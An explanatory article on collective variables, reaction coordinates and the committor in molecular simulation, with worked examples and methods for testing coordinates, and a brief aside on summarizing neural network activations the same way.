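# Collective variables and reaction coordinates in molecular simulation, and whether neural networks can be summarized the same way

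## What are collective variables, and why does molecular simulation need them?

A collective variable is a number computed from the positions of many atoms. Physicists and chemists use such numbers to describe a molecule, a liquid or a crystal without listing where every atom is. Examples include the twist of a molecular chain, the distance between a drug and its binding site, and the size of a crystal growing in a liquid. Collective variables are most needed in computer simulation, where a program produces the positions of thousands of atoms at billions of successive moments and researchers must then work out what happened.

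### Molecular dynamics and its clock

Molecular dynamics is the standard method for simulating matter atom by atom. In its classical form, which *In pursuit of an accurate spatial and temporal model of biomolecules* describes, every atom is a ball and every covalent bond a spring, and atoms with no bond between them still attract or repel one another through their electric charges and through short-range forces. A force field, meaning a set of formulas with empirical parameters for each atom, turns any arrangement of the atoms into a potential energy. Write R for the full list of atomic coordinates and U(R) for that energy. The force on an atom is then the downhill slope of U at its position. The program computes all the forces, applies Newton's second law to get the accelerations, moves every atom a tiny distance, and starts again from the new positions. The resulting record of positions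 is a trajectory. (Perfect springs cannot snap, so anyone who wants to simulate a chemical reaction usually has to swap the force field for a quantum-mechanical energy, which costs far more to compute, or for a machine-learned imitation of one.)

Each time step has to be shorter than the fastest vibration in the molecule, which limits it to a few femtoseconds (10^-15 seconds each), as *Molecular Simulations of Polymer‐based Drug Nanocarriers* explains. The steps have to run in order because each one starts from the positions that the last one produced, so extra processors can speed up a single step but can't run several steps at once. At two femtoseconds a step, simulating a tenth of a millisecond takes 50 billion steps.

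According to *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (Weare and Dinner, 2026), atom-by-atom simulations reach about 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, while the processes the review covers occur on timescales of about 10^-3 to 10^4 seconds, or from a millisecond to nearly three hours. Simulations therefore fall short by a factor of ten to a billion. Even simulating a single event would not be enough, because one crossing reveals very little about how often crossings happen or whether they all follow the same path.

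### Why molecules wait

The gap is a bigger problem because molecules mostly don't change steadily, so a short simulation can't be counted on to catch a proportionate part of the change. A protein or a liquid tends to stay near one kind of arrangement for a very long time, with its atoms jittering constantly, and then switch quickly to another. A metastable state is a region of arrangements where the system stays far longer than it takes to cross to another region, and the crossing is a rare event.

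Supercooled water is an everyday example. Jungblut and Dellago (2016) recount in *Pathways to self-organization* that in 1724 Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit left boiled water in sealed containers outdoors on winter nights as cold as −9 °C and found it still liquid. When he dropped in small ice crystals, it froze suddenly. Ice was the stable form at that temperature, but the liquid could not easily turn into it.

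Understanding what stood in the way requires the idea of free energy. At temperature T, an arrangement R occurs with a probability proportional to exp(−U(R)/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. The product kT is the thermal energy, roughly the energy that random jostling makes available to any one motion. It is the natural unit for everything that follows, and at room temperature it is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole. Any single low-energy arrangement is therefore more probable than any single high-energy one. In a system of ten thousand atoms, however, the useful quantity is the probability of a whole class of arrangements, such as all those in which two particular atoms are half a nanometre apart. Calculating it requires adding up the probabilities of all the arrangements in the class.

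Let s(R) be the collective variable, the rule that turns an arrangement into a number, and let s be one value of it. The free energy at that value, which Zhu, Trizio and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning*, give in an equivalent form, is

F(s) = −kT ln ∫ δ(s − s(R)) exp(−U(R)/kT) dR

up to a constant that does not depend on s. The delta function δ is a filter: it is zero unless the arrangement R has exactly the value s. So the integral runs over every possible arrangement, keeps only those with the right value, and adds up their Boltzmann weights. The logarithm and the factor −kT convert the total into an energy, with the sign chosen so that probable values of s get a low F. With two or more collective variables the same formula gives a free-energy surface.

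A small example shows how the free energy F differs from the energy U. Suppose that only one arrangement has s = 1, with energy zero, while a hundred arrangements have s = 2, each with energy 3 kT. Each arrangement at s = 2 is about one-twentieth as likely as the one at s = 1, but together the hundred have a weight of 100 × e^-3, or about 5, against 1. The free energy at s = 2 is therefore lower by kT ln 5, about 1.6 kT, even though the energy there is higher. The contribution from the number of arrangements is called entropy.

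Plot F against s and the metastable states appear as valleys. The ridge between two valleys is a free-energy barrier, and its height governs the wait. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out the relation in 1940, and Jungblut and Dellago go through the derivation. Picture the system as a particle at position s that slides down the slope of F while random kicks from its surroundings push it about:

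ds/dt = −(D/kT) dF/ds + √(2D) ξ(t)

Here D sets how fast the particle diffuses and ξ(t) is random noise, which takes the place of all the collisions that the equation leaves out. If the barrier is high, the particle rattles around in its valley until an unusual run of kicks carries it over the top, at a point s*. The average rate of escape is

rate = C · exp(−F(s*)/kT) / ∫ exp(−F(s)/kT) ds

with the integral over the valley. The fraction is the probability density of finding the particle at the very top. The prefactor C depends on the temperature, on how sharply the barrier curves there and on how fast the particle diffuses across it.

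The rate falls exponentially with barrier height, so raising the barrier by 10 kT, with everything else unchanged, lowers the rate by a factor of e^10, about 22,000. If a move without a barrier took a picosecond (10^-12 seconds), the wait with a 10 kT barrier would be roughly 22 nanoseconds, which any desktop machine can simulate for a small molecule. With a 20 kT barrier it would be about half a millisecond, already past the limit that Weare and Dinner give, and with a 30 kT barrier about eleven seconds.

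Collective variables make a trajectory readable, and they are also used in enhanced sampling. Most enhanced sampling methods push a simulation along chosen variables so that rare transitions happen often, then correct the statistics for the bias this introduces.

### Three names for such numbers

Researchers use several names for these quantities and do not always distinguish between them. "Collective variable" is the broadest term. *Response Theory Identifies Reaction Coordinates and Explains Critical Phenomena* (2023) defines it as any function of the full phase space (positions and velocities), though in practice most people use only positions. A collective variable does not have to be useful under this definition, so even the distance between two arbitrary hydrogen atoms at opposite ends of a protein qualifies.

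An order parameter is a collective variable, or a combination of several, that distinguishes the states of a system. The term comes from the physics of phase transitions, where an order parameter might distinguish liquid from crystal.

*Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* (2016) describes a reaction coordinate as "a single collective variable that quantifies progress in a chemical reaction", though chemists also use the term for folding and freezing. Jungblut and Dellago distinguish it from an order parameter, which only has to characterize the beginning and the end. A reaction coordinate varies continuously and has to describe every stage between them. Dividing a reaction coordinate at the top of the barrier into sides A and B gives an order parameter, but an order parameter does not necessarily give a reaction coordinate, because a number that correctly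 labels both ends may be meaningless in the middle.

Researchers disagree about what else a reaction coordinate should do. *Predicting reaction coordinates in energy landscapes with diffusion anisotropy* (2017) notes that the term has multiple definitions, often depending on its use. It proposes that jumps between metastable states, observed only through the coordinate, should be as close to memoryless as possible, so that the next jump depends on the present state and not on earlier ones. Another candidate is the committor, the probability that a system started from a given configuration reaches the end state before the starting state.

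### A reaction, a crystal and a protein

The simplest case is a hydrogen molecule breaking into two atoms. The obvious reaction coordinate is the distance between the atoms, which fully describes the molecule's shape if we ignore its position and orientation.

Crystallization loses a great deal. Here the usual choice is n, the number of particles in the largest crystalline cluster. To compute it, as Jungblut and Dellago explain, a program compares the surroundings of each particle with those of its neighbours, labels the particle crystalline if enough of the neighbours match, groups adjacent crystalline particles into clusters, and counts the biggest one. Thousands of positions become one integer. Why should that integer have a barrier? Classical nucleation theory, which dates from the first half of the twentieth century, answers with two competing terms. For a spherical nucleus of radius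 r,

ΔF(r) = −(4/3)πr³ρ|Δμ| + 4πr²γ

where ρ is the number of particles per unit volume in the crystal, |Δμ| is the free energy that each particle gains by joining it, and γ is the cost of each unit of surface between crystal and liquid. The gain grows with the volume and the cost with the area, so small nuclei tend to shrink and large ones to grow. The turning point is r* = 2γ/(ρ|Δμ|). Fahrenheit's ice crystals were already past it.

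The theory is only a rough guide (for a standard model liquid, its barrier height differs from the simulated one by about 20%), but it shows that a barrier's height depends on the variable used to describe the system. The barrier is finite when the nucleus is described by its diameter, but the formula gives an infinite barrier when the nucleus is described by its volume, even though the volume can be computed exactly from the diameter. This happens because the change of variable alters how densely the arrangements are packed near zero size. The freezing rate stays the same because, as Jungblut and Dellago point out, the factor that describes the motion also changes, and the two changes cancel. Quoting a barrier height without naming the variable is a common source of confusion.

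Protein folding is the hardest of these cases. A protein is a long chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a specific compact shape, its native structure. Zhu and colleagues note that folding often takes milliseconds or longer. A popular coordinate is the fraction of native contacts, Q, which is the share of residue pairs touching in the folded structure that also touch in the current configuration. If the folded protein has 100 such contacts and a half-folded one has 35 of them, Q = 0.35. Q does not depend on the water, on contacts that the folded structure lacks, or on which 35 native contacts have formed.

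The usual remedy is to add more variables, but this soon becomes impractical. Zhu and colleagues observe that simple, intuitive variables each cover only a few of the ways a molecule can move, so it is very easy to overlook an important one. They also note that many enhanced sampling methods need steeply more computation with every variable added.

### Alanine dipeptide

Researchers test most new methods in this field early on alanine dipeptide, a molecule small enough to simulate without special techniques. It has 22 atoms and therefore 66 coordinates, or 60 if one ignores its overall position and orientation. Despite its name, it contains only one alanine (an amino acid), with a small chemical cap on each end. Its bond lengths barely change, so two dihedral angles, which measure twists about bonds, describe most of the changes in its shape. Phi is the twist about the bond from the backbone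 nitrogen to the central carbon, and psi is the twist about the next bond along the backbone. A map with phi on one axis and psi on the other is called a Ramachandran plot.

In vacuum the map has three metastable states, called C5, C7eq and C7ax. *gen.parRep* (2018) places C7eq near phi = −75°, psi = 100° and C7ax near phi = 60°, psi = −60°. According to *Chasing Collective Variables using Autoencoders and biased trajectories* (2021), the molecule moves between C5 and C7eq fairly quickly but enters or leaves C7ax much more slowly. *Computing Transition Rates for Rare Event* (2018), which sorts the shapes into only two states, gives a barrier of about 8 kilocalories per mole between them. At 300 K that is about 13 kT, and the exponential factor alone is more than half a million.

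The waiting time is short enough to simulate directly, so the molecule is useful for checking other methods against plain simulation. *Contour forward flux sampling* (2019) did this for the move from C7ax to C7eq. The method gave 5.0 million crossings per second and direct simulation gave 4.8 million, so the molecule waits about 0.2 microseconds on average, or 100 million steps of two femtoseconds. Even in water at 400 K, waiting times for this 22-atom molecule differ by five powers of ten. In a 250-nanosecond simulation under those conditions, *Exploring the Free Energy Landscape* (2009) found characteristic times for direct moves from 0.30 picoseconds (from a state called alpha-prime to one called alpha-R) up to about 51,000 picoseconds (from C5 to a state called alpha-L).

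Phi and psi separate these states well, so they are good order parameters. But they are an incomplete reaction coordinate even here. *Contour forward flux sampling* notes, citing earlier work, that the reaction coordinate also includes a third dihedral angle, theta, which a Ramachandran plot does not show.

### The same question about neural networks

Neural networks, like molecules, involve too many numbers for a person to read. A neural network is a mathematical function made of simple stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by weights that a computer has tuned on examples, adds fixed offsets and applies a simple nonlinear function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations for that input. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible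 next token is. A large model can have thousands of activations per token in each of its many layers. Some researchers have begun to ask whether a few numbers can summarize the computation behind these activations and what those numbers might miss, just as chemists ask about atomic positions.

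## What would a perfect reaction coordinate be?

The committor comes closest to an agreed answer. To define it, pick a starting state A and an end state B, and take any configuration x. Start many simulations from x, each with fresh random velocities, and stop each one when it enters A or B. The fraction that enter B first, in the limit of very many simulations, is the committor q(x). It is 0 everywhere in A and 1 everywhere in B. A configuration with q = 1/2 is as likely to finish the reaction as to fall back, and the set of all such configurations serves as a definition of the transition state. Weare and Dinner point out that this definition needs no prior idea of the mechanism, so nobody has to guess beforehand which bond, angle or water molecule matters. (Researchers call the procedure shooting, and they also use it to test other coordinates.)

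The committor is older than molecular simulation. Roux (2022), in *Transition rate theory, spectral analysis, and reactive paths*, traces it to the chemist Lars Onsager, who introduced it in 1938, and dates its rediscovery to the late 1990s. Onsager was studying whether pairs of ions recombine, and he called the committor the splitting probability. In protein folding it is called p-fold, the chance that a partly folded chain folds completely before it unfolds. Any random process that can end in one of two ways has a committor. Petersen, Lichtinger and Covino (2026), in *Committors and Reaction Rates from Trial Functions That Violate the Boundary Conditions*, mention as examples the chance that a gene variant takes over a population before dying out, and forecasts of El Niño.

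### The equation behind it

Suppose a walker moves along a row of five squares numbered 0 to 4, where square 0 is A and square 4 is B. At each step it moves one square left or right with equal probability, but stays in place if the move would take it off the end. From square 2, by symmetry, it is equally likely to reach A or B first, so q is 1/2. From square 1 it moves to square 0 or square 2 with equal probability, so q is the average of 0 and 1/2, which is 1/4. The same reasoning gives 3/4 for square 3, so the committor on squares 0 to 4 is 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1.

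Molecules obey the same averaging rule. Physicists write it with an operator L, the generator of the dynamics, which takes any function f of the configuration and returns the average rate at which f starts to change when the system sets out from x:

Lf(x) = lim (E[f(X_τ) | X_0 = x] − f(x)) / τ, as τ → 0

Here X_τ is the configuration a short time τ after the start and E is the average over all the trajectories that could follow. The committor is the solution of

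Lq = 0 outside A and B, with q = 0 in A and q = 1 in B.

In words, a moment after leaving x, some trajectories have better odds of reaching B and others have worse odds, but the average over all of them is the same as at x. The expected waiting time m until the system reaches B satisfies a similar equation, Lm = −1, because the average remaining wait falls by exactly the time that has passed. For the walker, the expected waits from squares 0 to 4 are 20, 18, 14, 8 and 0 ticks.

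With thousands of atoms nobody can solve Lq = 0 on a grid, but in one dimension the solution is an integral. For a particle that diffuses along s on a free-energy profile F(s), with A at s = a and B at s = b,

q(s) = ∫_a^s [exp(F(s′)/kT) / D(s′)] ds′ / ∫_a^b [exp(F(s′)/kT) / D(s′)] ds′

where D is the diffusion coefficient. The sign in the exponent is the opposite of the one in the Boltzmann factor, so the integral picks up nearly all its value at the top of the barrier. A stretch that lies 10 kT below the top contributes about one part in 22,000 as much as a stretch of equal length at the top. The committor therefore stays close to 0 across the first valley, climbs over the ridge and stays close to 1 down the other side.

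The crossing rate depends on the barrier's width as well as its height. Roux simulated a diffusing particle on three double wells with barriers between five and six kT high. On the narrowest barrier, q was almost a step function, and the particle crossed from left to right about once every 2.3 nanoseconds. On the broadest, q rose gradually, and the particle crossed about once every 9 nanoseconds.

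The formula also gives a free-energy profile from a measured committor. If D is constant, F(s) is kT times the logarithm of the slope of q, up to an additive constant. Experimenters have tried this by stretching single molecules and recording their extension. According to *Molecular free energy profiles from force spectroscopy experiments* (2019), the result matches the profile from the ordinary histogram if the recorded extension moves like a particle diffusing on that profile. This condition can fail when the apparatus does not respond much faster than the molecule, because the recorded extension then mixes the motion of the two.

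### Every wrong guess reacts too fast

The committor also determines the reaction rate. Let J be the number of A-to-B transitions per unit time in a system at equilibrium. Then

J = ⟨(q(τ) − q(0))²⟩ / 2τ

where the brackets average over a long trajectory and τ is a short time interval. For the walker, each of the five squares holds it a fifth of the time and each hop has probability 1/2, so every link between neighbouring squares contributes 1/10 times the square of the step in q. There are four steps of 1/4, whose squares add up to 0.25. J is therefore 0.025, or one transition every 40 ticks. That agrees with the waiting times: 20 ticks to get from A to B and, by symmetry, 20 to get back.

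A wrong guess at the committor, such as 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 1, has squared steps of 0.01, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.01. These add up to 0.34, so the formula gives one transition every 29 ticks, a rate 36% too high. No guess with the right end values can give a rate below 0.025. The errors in this guess, measured as the guess minus the true committor, are 0, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0. Their squared steps add up to 0.09, exactly the difference between 0.34 and 0.25. The error always adds the sum of its own squared steps to the true total, and that sum cannot be negative.

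This is the variational principle for the committor, and it holds for molecules too. In the continuous case, for a molecule whose positions diffuse, the quantity to minimise is the Dirichlet energy,

E[u] = ∫ ρ(x) ∇u(x)ᵀ D ∇u(x) dx

where u is the trial function, ρ the equilibrium probability density and ∇u the direction and steepness of its increase. Petersen and colleagues state the result: among all functions that are 0 on A and 1 on B, the committor alone has the lowest energy, and that lowest energy is the rate J. The principle requires reversible dynamics, in which every move happens as often as its reverse at equilibrium. A system driven by an outside supply of energy gives no such guarantee. For reversible systems, though, a researcher with two candidate committors and the same equilibrium data can prefer the one with the lower rate without knowing the right answer, and some researchers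 now train neural networks on exactly this quantity.

Transition state theory, the traditional way to compute reaction rates, is a special case. It draws a surface between A and B and counts how often the system crosses it. For the walker, this means guessing committor values of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The only step is 1, which squared is still 1, so the estimated rate is four times too high. The method counts every hop from square 1 to square 2 as a completed reaction, including the many that go straight back. Roux describes such a step function as a crude approximation to the committor that works better for sharp barriers than for broad, flat ones.

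In a space of thousands of dimensions, it is hard to build a trial function that is exactly 0 on one state and exactly 1 on the other. Petersen and colleagues removed this requirement by dividing E[u] by the square of a quantity they call the fidelity. The fidelity is the value of u where trajectories enter B minus its value where they leave A, averaged over the reactive flow. The guess 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65, 0.8 has the wrong values at both ends, but its squared steps add up to 0.09 and its fidelity is 0.6, so the ratio is 0.09/0.36 = 0.25, the correct figure.

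A similar principle applies to free-energy profiles, where a poor coordinate tends to make the barrier look too low. It assigns the same value to configurations at the barrier and on either side of it, so the barrier region looks more populated than it is. In *Is Protein Folding Sub-Diffusive?*, the transition state had a higher free energy on an optimised folding coordinate than on a cruder one, and three basins that had overlapped became distinct. *Optimal Reaction Coordinate as a Biomarker for the Dynamics of Recovery* applied a related rule to measurements taken from kidney-transplant patients over time, choosing the combination that gave the highest profile of this kind.

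### The case for calling it ideal

Transition path theory uses the committor to describe how reactions happen. A transition path is a stretch of trajectory that leaves A and reaches B without returning to A. In a reversible system at equilibrium, a trajectory passing through x came from A with probability 1 − q and will go on to B with probability q. The chance that x lies on a transition path from A to B is therefore q(1 − q), which peaks at q = 1/2. The average of q(1 − q), divided by J, is the mean duration of a crossing. The walker takes 0.125/0.025 = 5 ticks on average to cross between the two ends, a quarter of the 20-tick wait. Unlike Kramers' formula, the theory does not assume that all transitions go over one pass, and it allows a path to cross the dividing surface any number of times.

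Weare and Dinner describe a case where this freedom mattered. Two insulin molecules bind to each other and have to separate before the hormone can act. Jeong and colleagues computed the committor for the separation from short simulations totaling 94 microseconds, and obtained a waiting time of about 100 milliseconds, about a thousand times the total simulated time. Earlier estimates from Kramers' theory and its extensions gave markedly shorter waiting times. Weare and Dinner attribute the difference to those estimates reducing the barrier to two dimensions.

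Other results also support the claim that q is the best possible coordinate for a given reaction. Alexander Berezhkovskii and Attila Szabo showed in 2005 that for diffusion over a single high pass in many dimensions, a one-dimensional Kramers calculation along the direction perpendicular to the q = 1/2 surface gives the same rate as the full multidimensional one. Krivov (2023), in *Nonequilibrium Optimal Reaction Coordinates for Diffusion*, states a broader result: for equilibrium dynamics, replacing the molecule with a particle diffusing along q gives the exact flux, mean waiting times and mean crossing times between any two values of q. This holds for landscapes of any complexity, without the usual assumption that everything else in the molecule relaxes faster.

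The committor can also be used to make the reaction happen. If we multiply the probability of each of the walker's hops by the ratio of q after the hop to q before it, the walker always goes right from square 1, three times in four from square 2, and twice in three from square 3. Every walk now reaches B, and the walks have exactly the same statistics as the successful crossings in the original game, including the average of 5 ticks. For a molecule, the equivalent is an added push toward higher q, strongest where q is small. *Splitting probabilities as optimal controllers of rare reactive events* (2024) reports that trajectories produced from the committor matched the statistics of the natural transition paths to numerical accuracy. For simulation methods that sort or multiply trajectories according to a measure of progress, Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre (2026), in *Approximating committor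 functions*, note that the committor is the measure that gives the smallest statistical error.

These strong results cover averages and the paths of one reaction, but not the full spread of crossing times. Suppose a reaction has a fast route and a slow one. Configurations at q = 1/2 on the two routes have the same committor value, so a model of a particle diffusing along q with one average speed cannot reproduce the crossing times of both. Krivov says that the model cannot give the spread very accurately unless the other motions are much faster, and that grouping the trajectories by pathway, with a committor for each group, would do better. Roux warns that motion along q may have memory even when the larger set of variables behind it moves without memory. Weare and Dinner call the committor "arguably the optimal reaction coordinate", and these limitations justify the qualification.

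### What the committor leaves out

The most basic objection is that someone has to choose the boundaries of A and B. This is easy for a breaking bond but harder for a folding protein. *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* lists several defensible ways to define "folded" (the distance from the crystal structure, the number of native contacts, the overall size) and notes that each would give a slightly different committor, with no criterion for choosing between them. It adds that the boundaries exist only in the modeller's description, since no experimental measurement depends on where they are. In systems with deep, well-separated valleys, moving the boundary of A a little changes almost nothing, because a system that starts anywhere in the valley visits all of it long before it escapes. This doesn't hold for proteins that have no stable fold and drift among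 many shallow valleys. Krivov notes that boundary states make no sense for a particle in a single bowl-shaped well.

A committor also describes only one transition at a time. A molecule with five long-lived states has ten pairs of them, each with its own q. Intermediates can make q hard to interpret even for a single pair. Weare and Dinner recount work on a voltage-sensing domain, the part of a membrane protein that moves when the voltage across the membrane changes. The free energy had two valleys when plotted against the electric charge displaced, which experimenters can measure. It had extra valleys near 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 when plotted against q. The committor thus distinguished three intermediates that the displaced charge had merged. But because q = 1/2 lay in a valley, anyone who took it for the top of a barrier would have mistaken an intermediate for a transition state.

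The committor is constant inside A and B by definition, and nearly constant in the rest of each valley. It therefore carries almost no information about how the molecule moves within a valley before leaving, although a slow rearrangement there may determine when it leaves. This flatness is also a practical problem, because steering a simulation along q exerts almost no force on the molecule until it is close to the barrier.

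For a system with inertia, the full committor depends on velocities as well as positions, because a configuration near the top of the barrier is more likely to reach B if its atoms are already moving that way. Most researchers use a committor of positions only, which in effect averages over the velocities. According to Pigeon and colleagues, this version is often a good collective variable even for systems whose velocities matter, but the full version may be worth having for reactions that cross the barrier quickly compared with the time friction takes to act. Krivov argues that positions recorded at very short intervals behave like a system out of equilibrium, because the molecule's momentum persists from one recording to the next. Such systems have two committors with different level surfaces, one for the ordinary dynamics and one for the dynamics run backwards. He proposes using the additive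 eigenvector instead, which selects groups of trajectories for which one coordinate works in both directions of time. This approach treats protein folding and unfolding as a repeating cycle and doesn't require boundary states.

Lastly, q measures how far a reaction has progressed but not how it happens. In the insulin simulations, the two molecules separated along four pathways, which involved rotations about different axes, and all four passed through q = 0.5. A chemist who knows that a configuration has q = 0.5 knows its odds of reaching each end state, but not which contacts have broken. The committor depends on every atom, and in the voltage-sensor study the researchers had to fit it with nine physical variables before they could describe the mechanism.

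### The slowest modes as a rival

Some researchers define the ideal coordinate without A and B. They begin with the transfer operator, which takes the probability distribution of a large collection of copies of the system and returns the distribution a fixed time later. Any starting distribution is the equilibrium one plus a sum of patterns, each of which fades at its own rate. An eigenfunction of the operator describes each pattern, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the pattern shrinks in each interval. Equilibrium does not fade, so its eigenvalue is 1. The eigenfunction with the next largest eigenvalue describes the pattern that takes longest to fade, and researchers call it the slowest mode.

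*Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* derives this choice from the requirement that a coordinate predict the collection's future distribution. The forecast uses only the equilibrium distribution and the coordinate's current average over the collection. The paper scores each candidate by its error on the worst possible starting distribution, and the slowest mode has the smallest such error. The slowest mode depends only on the dynamics and shows where the metastable states are, whereas the committor requires them in advance.

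The two ideals differ on the five-square walk. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the slowest mode is 0, 0.19, 0.5, 0.81, 1, while the committor is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1. The board has no barrier, so its two ends are not really states, and the choice of A and B affects the committor. If the middle square is made a hundred times less likely than the others, with correspondingly rarer hops onto it, it becomes a barrier. The committor is then 0, 0.005, 0.5, 0.995, 1 and the slowest mode is 0, 0.0025, 0.5, 0.9975, 1, which are the same for practical purposes. The slowest mode now decays by a quarter of a percent per tick, while the next slowest decays by about 95%.

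The committor and the slowest mode agree when there is such a separation, called a spectral gap. Roux writes the committor as approximately the slowest mode, shifted and rescaled, for a system with two metastable states and one slow process between them. *Identification of simple reaction coordinates* presents the same relation as expected but not proven. *Blind analysis of molecular dynamics* (2020) supports it with an example from protein folding. For a mutant of HP35, a 35-residue piece of the protein villin, the free-energy profile along the slowest mode agreed with the profile along the committor between the unfolded and native states.

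The committor and the slowest mode differ when the slowest process is not the one of interest. In alanine dipeptide in vacuum, the slowest mode tracks the moves into and out of C7ax. That mode is nearly useless for studying how C5 turns into C7eq, whereas the committor between those two shapes describes that change directly. The risk is worse in real simulations, where the slowest motion may be a side chain flip that has nothing to do with the reaction.

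Another advantage of the committor, provided that A and B are known, is that methods using the two states need much less simulation to converge, as *Identification of simple reaction coordinates* acknowledges. This is partly because, according to *Transition manifolds of complex metastable systems* (2017), finding the value of an eigenfunction at a single configuration requires an accurate transfer operator everywhere. The committor there needs only simulations started from that configuration, although each must run until it reaches A or B.

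A molecule with several energy valleys in a row has several slow eigenfunctions. *Data-driven Computation of Molecular Reaction Coordinates* (2017) notes that using them all as coordinates is often redundant, because position along the row would be enough. It uses a looser criterion, under which a coordinate is good if the slow eigenfunctions depend, to a close approximation, on its value alone. Many different functions meet this criterion, including the committor for a reaction between two deep valleys.

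## How can one test whether a chosen coordinate is good enough?

If a coordinate is good, configurations that share a value of it have nearly the same committor, which is the probability of reaching state B before state A. If their committors differ, the coordinate leaves out something that affects the outcome. Researchers can therefore test a coordinate by estimating the committor for a sample of configurations that share a value, without computing it for every configuration.

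### What shooting costs

Shooting M runs from a configuration gives only an estimate of its committor q. Each run independently ends in B with probability q, so the typical error is √(q(1−q)/M). For q = 1/2 and M = 100 the error is 0.05, and reducing it to 0.01 would take 2,500 runs. Weare and Dinner point out that the error is largest at q = 1/2, in the region that matters most for the rate.

The runs can also take very long if the system lingers in an intermediate. Peters and Trout (2006), in *Obtaining reaction coordinates by likelihood maximization*, advise making the runs longer and, if many still end in neither state, treating the intermediate as a state of its own.

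### The histogram test

Suppose the free energy barrier along a trial coordinate s peaks at s*. The researcher runs a simulation with a stiff restraint that keeps s close to s*, saves a few hundred configurations, starts several trajectories from each one to estimate its committor, and plots a histogram of the estimates. If s is a good reaction coordinate and s* marks the transition state, the histogram has one narrow peak at 1/2.

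Suppose two coordinates both give an average q of 0.5. With the first, every configuration has q = 0.5, and a hundred shots from each give estimates mostly between 0.45 and 0.55. With the second, half the configurations have q = 0.1 and half have q = 0.9, so the estimates form two separate clusters. Half of all runs reach B in both cases, so the average can't distinguish the coordinates. But none of the configurations selected with the second coordinate are transition states. Some feature it does not measure, perhaps another bond angle or the arrangement of the water, largely determines where each configuration will go.

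The shape of the histogram can help diagnose a poor coordinate. According to Peters and Trout, if the histogram is centred correctly but too broad, the coordinate needs another variable. Extra peaks at 0 or 1 suggest that the surface s = s* crosses the reaction pathway in the right place but also runs through a low-energy region off to the side.

The test is expensive. One of Peters and Trout's histograms took 32,000 trajectories, each half as long as a complete crossing.

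### Removing the shooting noise

A histogram from a limited number of shots is always wider than the true distribution of committors. With ten shots per configuration, even a perfect coordinate gives estimates with a standard deviation of 0.16, which could pass for a mediocre coordinate. In 2006 Baron Peters showed how to subtract the noise, and Peters (2010), in *p(TP|q) peak maximization*, restates the result. If the estimates have mean μ and variance v, the variance of the true committors is

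σ² = (Mv − μ(1−μ)) / (M−1)

In the example with ten shots, the perfect coordinate has v = 0.025, so σ² = (0.25 − 0.25)/9 = 0. The coordinate whose configurations split between 0.1 and 0.9 has v = 0.169, so σ² = (1.69 − 0.25)/9 = 0.16, which gives σ = 0.4, the true value. The correction needs at least two shots per configuration, because single shots give only zeros and ones, in the same expected proportions for both coordinates.

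Peters says that this usually gives μ and σ accurately with less than a tenth of the trajectories that a standard histogram test needs. He suggests σ below 0.15 as a minimum standard, the value at which a smooth distribution centred on 1/2 begins to look like a single peak.

### Counting transition paths

Best and Hummer published another test in 2005. It rests on the chance that a configuration lies on a transition path, which is q(1−q) for crossings from A to B and therefore

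2q(1−q)

for crossings in either direction, or 1/2 at most. This assumes diffusive motion, in which the molecule forgets its velocity so quickly that a run forwards in time and a run backwards end in A or B independently of each other. Averaged over all the configurations with the same value of s, the chance becomes 2(μ(1−μ) − σ²), as Peters shows. For a coordinate whose configurations all have q = 0.5 this is 0.5, and for the one split between 0.1 and 0.9 it is only 0.18.

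A long trajectory with many crossings gives the same quantity without shooting, because it is the fraction of time spent at each value of s that belongs to transition paths. Best and Hummer adjusted their coordinates to maximize the peak of this curve. From the peaks they reported, Peters calculates σ = 0.23 for their study of a small three-helix protein and σ = 0.12 for their study of protein G, and only the second value meets his standard.

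Peters also proves that raising the peak improves a coordinate only at the transition state. He illustrates this with simulations of methane in a gas hydrate, an ice-like solid in which water molecules form cages around gas molecules. The methane hops to an empty neighboring cage. By symmetry, a coordinate that measures progress along a straight line has the same halfway surface as a curved one, so the peak test would rate them equally. Yet the free-energy calculation along the straight line gave results that depended on the simulation's history, because methane leaves a shallow intermediate in a direction that the line does not follow. The calculation converged along the curved coordinate. The histogram test can catch such errors if researchers also apply it to surfaces where q should be, say, 0.3 or 0.7, but Peters notes that most studies check only q = 1/2.

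The chance of being on a transition path has a ceiling of 1/2 only for diffusive motion. In a fast reaction with little friction, a molecule at the barrier top that is moving towards B almost certainly came from A, so this chance can approach 1. *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction* (2026) notes that most chemical reactions have steep barriers and short crossings, unlike folding and assembly, the processes for which researchers have mostly learned committors.

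The relation is also a check on machine-learned committors. *Path Sampling for Rare Events Boosted by Machine Learning* (Minh and Sarupria, 2026) describes a method that trains a neural network on shooting outcomes and stops when the number of transition paths observed matches the sum of 2q(1−q) over the network's predictions. A matching total is weaker evidence than a histogram test, since a network that swapped the committors of two configurations would predict the same total. Minh and Sarupria recommend building the histogram test into the method.

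### Ranking many candidates at once

The histogram test evaluates one coordinate at a time, and each new coordinate needs a new set of configurations. Peters and Trout instead collected the shooting outcomes first and then scored every candidate coordinate on the same data.

They obtained the data from a version of transition path sampling, a method that generates new crossings by altering old ones. For every shooting point they saved the configuration and the state that each end of the trajectory reached. They then combined candidate variables v₁, v₂ and so on into a trial coordinate

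s = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … − α₀

and assumed that the committor rises along it as q = (1 + tanh s)/2, an S-shaped curve that passes through 1/2 at s = 0. The likelihood of a trial coordinate is the probability it gives to the outcomes that actually occurred: multiply together q for every end that reached B and 1 − q for every end that reached A. Suppose that one run reached B and another reached A. A coordinate that predicted q = 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second has a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one that predicted 0.5 for both has 0.25. A computer adjusts the weights α until the likelihood is as high as possible, and the coordinate with the highest score wins.

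Peters and Trout used the Bayesian information criterion to decide when to stop adding variables, because adding one never lowers the best score. Under this criterion, an extra variable has to raise the log-likelihood by at least half the logarithm of the number of outcomes.

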